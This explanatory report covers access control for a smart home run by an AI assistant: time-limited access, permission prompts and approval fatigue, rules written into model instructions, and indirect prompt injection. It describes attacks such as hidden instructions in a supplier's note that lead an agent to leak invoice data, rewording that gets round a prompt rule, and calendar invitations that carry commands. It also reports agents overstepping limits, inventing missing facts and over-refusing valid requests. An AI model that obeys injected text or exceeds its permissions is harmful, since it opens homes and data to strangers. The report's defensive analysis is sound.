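The cleaner seems an easy case for a time limit. *Mi Casa es Su Casa ("MiSu")* (Alghamdi, Akter and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental app that lets an owner choose the days, hours and individual actions for each guest. The owner could let the cleaner lock and unlock the front door on Tuesdays from nine to twelve, with no access to the window or the boiler, and wouldn't need to send a new link every week.

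MiSu can also block a guest whenever the owner is near the house, which would shut out this household's cleaner if the owner worked from home on Tuesdays. The 2022 version sent alerts only when the owner had the app open, and its designers had not yet tested it with users.

Time limits are much less useful for the lodger, who comes and goes at all hours. If access ended with the tenancy, the owner wouldn't have to remember to remove an old lodger. But if they extend the tenancy and nobody updates the app, the lodger will be locked out without warning. A careful design would warn both people before access ends and leave the lodger a physical key.

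Separate accounts for each person create another problem for the lodger, because MiSu's log lets the owner see who used each device and when. This is a reasonable record of work for a cleaner who visits once a week, but it also records every evening the lodger goes out. Zhang, Agarwal and Fredrikson propose "ephemeral ownership", in which someone can register with a device for a limited period and become a co-owner of the sensitive data it produces. This might give the lodger some say over the log, but the device's administrator still decides who may register, and the proposal doesn't cover who may open the door.

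Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2020) designed *Kratos* to decide automatically between users who want incompatible things. Whoever adds a new user specifies that user's priority level, whether they may add or remove devices, and when their access expires. Each user can then state demands and restrictions. In the paper's example, a mother wants to bar a guest from the front-door lock between midnight and six, the father wants to allow the guest access, and the guest wants to come in at three.

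Kratos calls a conflict hard when no setting satisfies everybody. A disagreement over the thermostat may be a soft conflict, in which the ranges people want overlap and the software can choose a temperature in the overlap. Kratos uses priority levels to help settle conflicts, and a separate component checks every command against the resulting rules before a device carries it out. When a guest's time runs out, the software removes the guest from the system.

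*Who's Controlling My Device?* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2022) presents an extended version and a survey of 72 people. Of these, 64 (89%) said they had needed to revisit a device's settings after someone else in the household changed them, and 68 (94%) wanted software to end guests' access automatically. The paper tests the new version on 337 rules containing 231 conflicts and reports that it resolved the conflicts and detected five kinds of threat with complete success. Forty-three people tried it and rated it 4.6 out of 5 on average.

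These results are encouraging, but the designers chose the threats and ran the tests themselves. The original Kratos excluded malicious apps from its threat model, so it was not built to stop the fake battery monitor. Most survey respondents were under 35, and only 14 had a smart lock.

Kratos would work well for the cleaner. The owner could give her a low priority and access only on Tuesday mornings, and the software would refuse her on Wednesday. The priority levels are a serious problem for the lodger. If the owner ranks higher and wants the door closed to everyone else after midnight, a system that favours higher priority could lock the lodger out of their own home. Applying the owner's ranking consistently wouldn't make it fair. A lodger's right to enter should be a fixed rule that the owner's preferences can't override, at least until the tenancy ends.

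All these schemes also assume that households will bother to write rules. Malkin, Luo and colleagues doubt this in *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*. People often share one account and password, which makes it impossible to apply a rule to the lodger alone. In an earlier trial by Zeng and Roesner, most participants stopped using detailed controls and trusted one another instead.

One proposed alternative lets people in the house add themselves to a device, for instance by scanning a code on it. The software notifies the existing users, who can remove the newcomer. The prospect of an awkward conversation is supposed to discourage abuse. In surveys of 604 people, around 20% preferred this to existing methods, and nearly 40% did for some uses, such as reviewing the data that locks and cameras collect.

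Relying on notifications could work for a lodger who wants to adjust the heating, since the lodger and the owner have to go on living together. It is a poor way to control a front door, because the notification arrives after the newcomer already has access. Malkin and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails with one-time visitors and in abusive relationships, where the person misusing the device may not care who finds out.

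The AI assistant weakens all of these remedies in the example household, because they apply rules to whoever sends the command, and the assistant uses the owner's tokens. If the cleaner asks the assistant to open the door, her own Tuesday limit never applies. The owner could fix part of this by giving the assistant a separate account with fewer rights. The assistant would then sometimes be unable to open the door when the owner wanted it to, which is an acceptable drawback for a limit that still works when the assistant makes a mistake.

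## Permission prompts and how people answer them

The owner of the example household could have the assistant ask permission each time before it unlocks a door, instead of giving it fewer rights. The protection this gives depends on how the owner answers, and research on how people answer such prompts is not very reassuring.

### From installation to the moment of use

Early Android phones asked for permission once, when a person installed an app. The screen listed the permissions the app would have, out of 134 possible in Android 2.2, and the person could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported what people did with these screens, based on an online survey of 308 Android users and laboratory interviews and observations of another 25.

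In both the survey and the laboratory study, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Even the researchers initially had the wrong answer to their question about the camera permission, because they discovered only after writing it that any app could view or edit the phone's photos without permission.

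One in five laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, and Felt and colleagues thought such people might protect others by writing reviews. This could work for an app with thousands of users, but a request to open one particular front door has no reviews to consult. Tian, Zhang and colleagues note in *SmartAuth* that few users of home apps understand permission screens or act on them either, even though the app may be requesting control of a lock.

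Apple's phones asked later, when an app first tried to use something sensitive, which gave the user some idea why the app wanted it. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues criticised both methods in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). Approval at installation lets an app use a resource at any time afterwards, whether or not the user is doing anything that needs it. A first-use prompt often appears when the user already intends to say yes, so it seems pointless and teaches people to ignore prompts.

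One proposal is to treat an action the user would take anyway as permission. An app that needs the camera would include a camera button provided by the operating system, and pressing it would take the picture and give the app permission to take it. The system would activate the button only after it had been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so a malicious app couldn't slide it under a moving finger. For a lock, the phone's operating system could provide the unlock button, and each press would open the door once.

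Treating a button press as permission works well when the owner is standing outside, but it does not help when an assistant unlocks the door at ten because of a calendar entry, since nobody has pressed anything.

A third approach is to ask at each use and take the circumstances into account. *ContexIoT* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a system for home-device apps after other researchers had found design flaws that exposed people to break-ins and theft. Under such a system, an owner who lets an app unlock the door when they arrive home has not also agreed to let it unlock the door at three in the morning. This follows least privilege more closely than a single approval for the lock, but every new situation can trigger another prompt.

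AI agents make that burden much heavier. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody may know what an agent will need until it is working, so a list of permissions at installation can't cover it. Asking each time interrupts the person so often that it defeats the purpose of having an agent.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

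In August 2026, Yan tested three ways of handling this problem. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and tidying travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the participant's private messages.

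Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. For another 44, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

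Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection. Participants who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with automated review blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote their own rules blocked about 40%. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead in every group, so no group did well by refusing everything.

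The main problem was that the 35 participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through, which left 199 for participants to judge during the day. They approved 133 of those, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. All but two participants approved at least one.

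Many people chose "ask" for actions involving private information. Every such action turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without getting in the way of any task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", though they couldn't have known how the actions would turn out when they wrote the rule.

People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who had to approve everything, which is harder to explain. Selection probably explains some of the difference, because people who chose "never" for private information didn't see those prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. But across everyone in each group, the assistant still read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people with rules, compared with 12 of the 34 with per-action approval. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful.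 The experiment can't establish the reason, and Yan doesn't claim that it does.

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an owner's confidence in a permission system is poor evidence that it works. Participants' earlier statements didn't reliably predict what they would approve either. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had to decide on an overreach action of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

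None of these actions involved a door, and nobody could lose money or messages. Yan's wider classification of tools includes control of physical things, but none of the four rules in the experiment covered it. People might take more care over a lock than over a $12 insurance policy. Participants did distinguish between actions to some extent. With per-action approval, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling, which would be useful information for a burglar. But in the group with rules, 15 of the 31 people asked to approve the announcement did so.

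Another weakness is that Yan added 19 people to the rules group after the random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap between rules and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points, so they don't explain the result.

A working version would need software to decide which rule covers which tool. Yan built a prototype in which an AI model reads each tool's name, description and list of arguments. In a simulation, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. It also labeled each tool, not each call, so the "control_device" tool described earlier would get the same label whether the agent was dimming a lamp or opening the window.

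### When people stop reading

Yan's participants finished the study in about eleven minutes, while an owner might answer prompts for years. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works, and they say that one programming task can produce dozens of requests. Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine requests less carefully, or not at all, after answering many of them.

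Most of the evidence about agents comes from programmers, who should understand the requests better than most people. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to flatter themselves in answers like these, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

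Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. But people approve about thirteen requests for every one they refuse, which can make approval a habit.

Some people turn the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them. The user's review of the agent's actions, or the lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent ran with automatic approval, often because the user had switched on a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. A few reports involved both.

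In one case, a user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file, and the agent asked permission to run a dense line of code that checked for the file, changed it and searched the result. Short prompts can be just as unhelpful. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

These reports can't show how often prompts fail, since people rarely complain publicly about a prompt that worked. The problems in the 105 reports also often had other causes, such as the model choosing the wrong action. Still, the reports suggest that if a household assistant asks about every lamp, the owner may switch off all its prompts, including those for the door.

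### Twenty harmful requests

Even a careful person will eventually make a mistake if the requests keep coming. Suppose the owner approves a harmful request only 5% of the time, which is far below the average for any of Yan's three groups. The chance of refusing one is 0.95. If the decisions are independent, the chance of refusing 20 in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of approving at least one is therefore

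1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If an owner receives n harmful requests and approves each with probability p, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance down to 5% over 20 requests, the owner could approve only about one harmful request in 390, which is too much to expect of someone who is busy with another task, such as cooking dinner.

If the assistant sent five prompts a day and one in a hundred was harmful, it would take 400 days for one house to receive twenty harmful requests.

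The assumption of independence is doubtful, and the errors go in different directions. People differ, so the 5% could be an average over twenty owners, of whom one approves everything and nineteen never approve anything harmful. The chance that a randomly chosen owner approves at least one of twenty harmful requests is then 5%, not 64%, although the careless owner approves all twenty. An owner who spots the first harmful request may also disconnect the assistant, so the other nineteen never arrive.

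Fatigue, however, raises the risk. If the chance of approval rises steadily from 5% for the first harmful request to 10% for the twentieth, the chance of at least one approval is about 79%. An attacker can also learn from refusals and send the next request when the owner is expecting a visitor. If the prompt has an "always allow" button, pressing it once by mistake can approve every later request. The 64% figure illustrates how small errors add up, but it is not a forecast for any particular house.

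### How much a prompt should say

Better prompts could lower the chance of a mistake on each request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. Each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were harmful.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name seems harmless, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

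The researchers gave 20 people each of four interfaces. The two most detailed contained the same facts. One listed everything the agent had done in chronological order, while the other linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence above the buttons.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
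| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary short prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. Giving them more information helped considerably, but they took longer to read it and found it more tiring. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence-based version reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, the two versions did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

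Even with the best version, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. At that rate, again assuming that each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one of five harmful requests would be 75%. The volunteers also had reason to be more alert than an owner at home, because half of the requests they saw were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare.

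The experiment is still useful for designing an unlock prompt. An uninformative one reads:

> The assistant wants to unlock the front door. Allow?

The owner would see the same words for a plumber they had booked, a cleaner on the wrong day and a stranger's calendar invitation. The researchers recommend quoting the user's original instruction, giving the exact action, stating its combined effect, and letting the user check the evidence and see any gaps in it. Applied to the door, that might produce:

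> Unlock the front door now and leave it unlocked until 10:15? Your instruction was "Let in tradespeople I have booked." This request is based on the calendar entry "plumber, 10 am", which came from an emailed invitation that you have not accepted. Anyone outside could come in while you are out. The person at the door has not been identified.

An owner who had not booked a plumber would have several chances to notice. The buttons could say "Keep locked" and "Unlock once", which are harder to confuse than "Deny" and "Allow". There should be no "always" option.

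The facts in the prompt must come from ordinary software that records what the assistant did, not from the assistant's own account. Otherwise, an attacker who has misled the assistant could also influence the explanation the owner reads. The recording software can also be wrong, and a confident but false summary might be more dangerous than no summary. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would notice that such a summary was false.

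More detail in a prompt can also intrude on other people's privacy. It would help the owner to know whether anybody else is at home, but including this in the prompt would reveal each time the lodger went out.

### Fewer prompts, kept for the door

Long prompts are practical only if they are rare. If the assistant asked about every lamp and temperature change, 20 times a day, the owner would spend about 33 hours a year answering, based on the experiment's median time for a short prompt. Two detailed unlock prompts a week would take less than an hour a year.

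Some evidence suggests that people save their attention for important requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But people can ignore even rare prompts, so a prompt has to be informative as well as rare. Most people install apps only occasionally, yet the great majority of Android users ignored the permissions screen. They had already chosen the app and the screen delayed them, much as an unlock prompt might delay an impatient owner letting in an expected visitor.

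Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so the agent can work without asking about each one. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The file system still asks before the agent reads something secret, because nobody can undo that. Software should ask before unlocking a door for the same reason.

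For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would suit switching a lamp or changing the heating by one degree. The assistant should ask and wait for an answer before it opens the ground-floor window, turns the boiler off for a day in January, or unlocks the front door on its own initiative. It does not need to ask again when the owner has just requested that the door be opened and entered a PIN.

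Software could instead learn from the owner's past answers and stop asking. Wu and colleagues used answers from 205 participants to build a model that predicts people's decisions about sharing data with AI agents. The model was right 85.1% of the time. That may be good enough for restaurant preferences, but roughly one wrong decision in seven is far too many for a lock. Such a system could also learn the owner's bad habits. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show that the person was tired.

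The lodger and the cleaner should have their own keys or accounts for ordinary access instead of depending on these prompts. This also removes many of the routine requests that would lead the owner to tap "Unlock once" out of habit, without reading.

A prompt also needs a default for when nobody answers. The door can stay locked for a plumber, who can ring the bell or come back later, but a paramedic needs a way in that doesn't depend on the owner looking at a phone.

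## Access rules written into an AI model's instructions

An owner who is tired of answering permission prompts could write a rule once and let the assistant apply it. In the example household, the owner might add this to the model's instructions: "Unlock the front door only for the owner." Adding the rule takes a few seconds and no programming, and written rules can cover situations that no settings page has a switch for. But only the model enforces the rule, and it can make mistakes.

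### What the model does with the rule

When someone tells the assistant to "unlock the front door", its software assembles one text containing the model's instructions (including the owner's rule), the tool descriptions, the earlier conversation, anything the assistant has looked up, such as today's calendar, and the new request. The software usually marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give the instructions more weight than the rest. The model still processes everything as a single sequence.

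The model uses that sequence to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The result may be a refusal or a tool call to "unlock_door". The rule makes a refusal more likely, but no program checks the speaker's identity against a list and blocks the request if it doesn't match, the way a lock maker's server checks a PIN.

*Agentic security*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, warns that the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a forbidden one on the next, partly because the software often picks at random among likely continuations. Removing the randomness makes responses to identical requests more consistent, but a different calendar entry or slightly different wording still changes the model's input and can therefore change its response.

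A prompt rule can fail because the model lacks a fact the rule depends on, because the model has the facts but misapplies the rule, or because someone manipulates the model. A better model mainly helps with misapplied rules. It can't supply a missing fact, and it may still be open to manipulation.

### Who is "the owner"?

To apply the rule "only for the owner", the model has to identify who is asking. If the software gives it only the words "unlock the front door", even a very capable model can't do that. It could refuse everybody, request a name that anyone could give, or guess.

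Models often guess when they lack information. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, cites a test with ambiguous instructions in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. A home assistant could easily do the same with identity and assume that the person asking for a door to be unlocked lives there, since that is usually true.

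The software can supply some of the missing facts. If the lodger sends the request from a separate account, the software can add "request from: lodger" to the text. That label is as reliable as the login behind it. But a few lines of ordinary code could then check whether the lodger is on a list of permitted people, so there is little reason to leave that check to a model.

Prompt rules are more useful for conditions that are hard to program, such as "let in anyone I'm expecting", but those conditions often depend on facts that no device records. The calendar may show that the owner expects a plumber, but not that the person outside is the plumber. The owner can write the rule without noticing that this information is missing, and the assistant may never point it out.

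### Mistakes without an attacker

The inbox incident described earlier happened without an attacker. Yan concludes from it that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily enforce a limit, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. One incident can't show how often this happens.

Tests of home commands give a better idea of how often models make mistakes. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such tests, has 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 generated instructions. Each model received a description of every device in the home, its current state and the commands it accepts, followed by a user's request.

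Many of the requests were invalid because they named a device that wasn't there or a function the device lacked. One was for a stronger setting on the air purifier in a storage room that had none, and the correct response was an error message. Mixed requests had valid and invalid parts, and the model had to carry out the valid parts and reject the others. Li and colleagues included invalid requests because people misspeak or may be drunk, and they list a door unlocked by mistake as one of the dangers.

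HomeBench tests whether a model refuses impossible requests, not whether it enforces rules about who may do what. Both tasks require the model to compare a request with facts in the text and hold back when they don't match. Refusing impossible requests is arguably easier, because deciding whether a room contains an air purifier takes no judgement.

The researchers tested 13 models, with and without four worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of requests that two OpenAI models handled entirely correctly:

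| Type of request | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, valid | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| One device, invalid | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Several devices, all valid | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Several devices, all invalid | 0.0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several devices, mixed | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

Some of these failures would be harmless at a door. About a third of GPT-4o's errors involved the format of the answer, such as unwanted quotation marks around a setting. In 43%, the model overlooked information in the description of the home, which is more worrying because a prompt rule is also information in the text. In 28%, it wrongly rejected a valid request. (A single request could contain several kinds of error.)

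The 38.5% for mixed requests looks terrible, but the length of the requests could explain most of it. They contained about six operations on average. If a model gets each operation right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right with probability

0.85^6 ≈ 0.38.

The result doesn't show that an improper command is especially hard to spot among proper ones. But the owner might say "lock the back door, turn the boiler down and let the cleaner in", and each extra item gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

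These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In October 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez reported results for six models, some of them newer, on a random sample of 250 of HomeBench's mixed requests. They measured performance with the F1 score, which gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the model's commands that were correct, with recall R, the share of the required commands that the model issued:

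F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Without special preparation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini and one of xAI's Grok models scored between 86% and 87%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.0%, and two older open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, scored 46.4% and 34.3%. The Grok model scored highest, at 89.9%, after the researchers used software to improve its prompt. The margin of error was up to 6.2 percentage points, so the leading models can't be ranked with confidence.

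These scores can't be compared with the 38.5% for o3-mini, because that figure counts only requests with no mistakes. In the original study, o3-mini had already scored 85.6% on F1. A model can therefore score near 90% and still make a mistake in a large share of the requests. The score also doesn't distinguish a wrongly dimmed lamp from a wrongly opened door.

It is also hard to tell how much the models have improved. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its F1 score without examples was 23.2% in the first and 79.0% in the second. The model was the same, so most of that difference must come from how the researchers set up and scored the tests. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also chose models partly for their low cost, and more expensive ones may do better.

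Letting the models work in a loop, in which they reason, act and look at the result before continuing, didn't help much, and it slightly lowered most models' scores on the mixed requests. The researchers also ran 25 tests of recovery from failures such as power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life. No model scored above 49% on these with any method. The sample is small, but the result matters because a household would most need an assistant to interpret a door rule sensibly in an emergency.

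A high refusal rate alone is not evidence of good judgement, because an assistant that refuses most requests would keep out residents as well as burglars. Companies often shrink models to make them cheaper to run, and one way to do this is pruning, which removes parts of a model. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's Alexa Home AI group found that one heavily pruned model took no action on 99.9% of HomeBench's impossible requests, but it also refused 80.8% of the valid ones, compared with 7.7% before pruning.

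Pruned models also lost accuracy on details sooner than on the general action. With half of the model removed, accuracy fell on average by 24.2 points for choosing the device and 21.1 for choosing the operation. The gap is small, but it suggests that a pruned model might correctly choose "unlock" but apply it to the wrong door.

### When a refusal depends on earlier requests

Many AI models also refuse some requests because their developers trained them to avoid causing harm. These refusals may not reliably catch what the prompt rule missed, because they can depend on things that should have nothing to do with permission.

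For *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) wrote 400 harmful requests for agents in 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email account and a healthcare portal. The requests involved fraud, invasion of privacy, unauthorized access and manipulation of other people. The researchers presented each request either at the start of a session or after the agent had completed 1 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as listing files or checking a balance. They used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether the agent carried out the harmful action or intended to.

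All seven models tested were least safe when the harmful request came first. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, behaved safely in 5.7% of cases with no earlier task, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after twenty. The safest model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. The ordinary tasks contained nothing about safety.

The researchers then altered parts of the earlier conversation to find out what caused the change. With Llama-3.3-70B, twenty real tasks raised the safety rate from about 24% to 62%. The rate was 86% when they kept the user's requests but replaced the agent's answers with agreeable phrases such as "Sure, I can help", and only 26% when they kept the answers but replaced the requests with random text. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that a series of ordinary requests gradually puts the model into the role of an agent, which makes it more cautious.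 The pattern was less clear in some other models.

Whatever the cause, a former partner's ability to open the door shouldn't depend on whether they first asked about the weather. The problem is also likely to affect doors more than most devices, because "unlock the front door" may well be the first thing someone says to the assistant after coming home.

Sun and colleagues recommend a "warm-up" of five to ten ordinary tasks before an agent deals with risky requests. In their tests, this made agents safer without making them less useful, as long as the agent's real answers stayed in the conversation. The warm-up takes little effort, and a home assistant's developer could probably automate it. But even after twenty tasks, the safest model failed on about 8% of the harmful requests.

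The seven models were fairly small, and larger ones may refuse more consistently. A more basic problem would remain, because models learn to refuse requests that look harmful, and an unauthorized request to unlock a door often looks innocent. A former partner who still has a working account can ask politely, in the same words the lodger would use. The model might refuse if the former partner mentioned wanting to frighten someone, but they have no reason to say so.

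### Wording that gets round a rule

People can also look for wording that gets round a prompt rule. In 2026, AWS and the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, published guidance for companies that use AI agents. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

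In Rittenhouse and Johnson's main example, an agent's instructions tell it to show an employee only the company records that the employee may see, but the employee talks it into revealing more. They write that "the model is never the control" and recommend applying the employee's permissions when the software fetches the records, so that the model never receives anything it should keep secret. A home system can't withhold the front door from the model in the same way, but other software can refuse the model's tool call to open it.

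AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its advice to the US government, argues that developers can tell a model to respect a limit, but the model can't reliably enforce it, and an attacker's text can override the instruction. AWS has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software that enforces limits from outside the model. But the argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Uppala's tests of prompt rules support it. AWS also leaves open the possibility that specialised AI agents will later replace some fixed limits.

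A request can get around a rule without looking like an attack. Kiteworks' *Enforce AI Agent Access Control at the Data Layer* (2026), an article from another company that sells access controls, recounts an experiment in which someone asked an agent for the Social Security number in its owner's email. The agent refused, but when the person asked it to forward the whole email, it sent the email with the number included.

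Similarly, a model that controls a home might correctly refuse to "unlock the door for the courier" but then agree to run the owner's "arriving home" routine, which turns on the hall light, raises the heating and unlocks the door. The owner could add a sentence about routines to the model's instructions, but would still have to anticipate every other indirect way to open the door. An attacker who can't speak to the assistant may be able to put instructions in something it reads, such as a calendar invitation.

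### Turning a sentence into a rule that a program can check

Plain language still has an advantage over computer code, because the owner, who knows what the rule should be, can write it. Usually, one person describes a policy and a developer programs it. *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parent who thinks a lock will refuse guests after 10 pm. The developer has misunderstood, and the restriction ends at midnight, so a guest can walk in at 2 am without the parent knowing that anything is wrong.

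Their system, LACE, uses an AI model to translate the owner's sentence into a structured rule before anyone relies on it. In the paper's format, the cleaner's permission might become:

```
{
  "subject": ["cleaner"],
  "resource": ["front door"],
  "action": ["unlock"],
  "effect": "allow",
  "conditions": ["day == 'Tuesday'", "time >= 09:00", "time <= 12:00"]
}
```

LACE then checks whether the structured rule means the same as the original sentence. It also looks for conflicts between rules using a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If one rule lets the cleaner in at eleven on Tuesdays and another keeps everyone out until noon, the solver should find the contradiction.

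Translating access rules is harder than it looks because their effect depends on what the system does when no rule applies. "Children may watch television on weekends" doesn't forbid anything on weekdays, and "Children may not watch television on weekdays" doesn't permit anything on weekends, so the two aren't strictly equivalent, although Cheng and colleagues describe them that way. If a lock refuses entry by default, "the cleaner may come in on Tuesdays" is enough to let her in on Tuesdays only. If the only rule were "the cleaner may not come in on other days", she would be locked out on Tuesdays too.

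When a request arrives, LACE converts it to the same structured format and searches for relevant rules with similar meanings. For complicated or ambiguous requests, an AI model uses those rules to generate a decision and an explanation. Finally, a conventional program called Open Policy Agent checks the decision against the rules.

Cheng and colleagues report that the rules LACE generates are 100% correct and that its decisions about requests are up to 88% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.79. The 100% applies to rules that have already passed the automatic checks, so the model may still mistranslate some sentences on its first attempt. LACE reached 88% with DeepSeek-V3 and did worse with GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Even at 88%, about one decision in eight is wrong, and these figures don't separate errors that would let someone in from errors that would keep someone out.

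The difference between 100% and 88% makes sense, because writing a rule and applying it to a messy situation are separate tasks. LACE still depends on AI for several of the steps:

| Step | What performs it | How it could go wrong at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the owner's sentence | AI model | It leaves out a condition, such as the hours |
| Compare the rule with the sentence | Automated language analysis | It accepts a faulty translation |
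| Look for contradictions | Solver | It finds conflicts between rules, but not a rule the owner forgot to write |
| Find the rules that apply to a request | Similarity search | It misses a rule that forbids the action |
| Decide a complicated request | AI model | It misreads the situation |
| Check the decision | Open Policy Agent | It applies the correct rule to incorrect facts |

Cheng and colleagues partly acknowledge that the similarity search is a weak point. They note that such methods tend to respond to similar wording and can miss logical differences, so a rule that allows something may look very much like one that forbids it. The final check has a different limitation, because if the software records "it's the cleaner" as a request from the cleaner, Open Policy Agent will apply the cleaner's permissions to whoever said it.

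An owner could get most of the benefit with much less risk by using the model only to write the rule. AWS offers something like this for companies, which can describe a policy in ordinary language, review the translation and have a conventional program enforce it. In the example household, the software could show the owner a few results before the rule takes effect: the door would open for the cleaner at ten on Tuesday, stay locked for the cleaner at ten on Wednesday, and open for the lodger at three in the morning on any day. These results are much easier to check than the structured rule, and the owner has to check them only once.

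The software would also need a way to identify which tools the rule covers. In a test of Yan's prototype, the model's labels for what each tool does exactly matched the human labels for 69 of 100 tools it hadn't seen before. The test set deliberately included difficult cases, and the prototype asked the user when it was unsure. A house has few enough tools that the owner or the developer could list every one that can open a door, including the "arriving home" routine.

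Some instructions can't be translated into structured rules. "Let in anyone who seems genuine" contains no condition that a program can test, so a model that converted it would have to invent one. The software should tell the owner this and either ask for a more specific rule or send the affected entry requests to the owner's phone for a decision.

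## Commands hidden in the text an assistant reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the assistant will read for its user, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. The assistant may fail to distinguish these instructions from the user's own and carry them out with the user's authority. Even a clear rule about who may open the door is of little use when this happens.

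In the example household, a stranger who emails the owner a calendar invitation has no account with the lock maker, no token and no PIN. The assistant has the owner's tokens, and it reads the invitation because the owner asked what was happening today. If it then follows a command hidden in the invitation and opens the window, it is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

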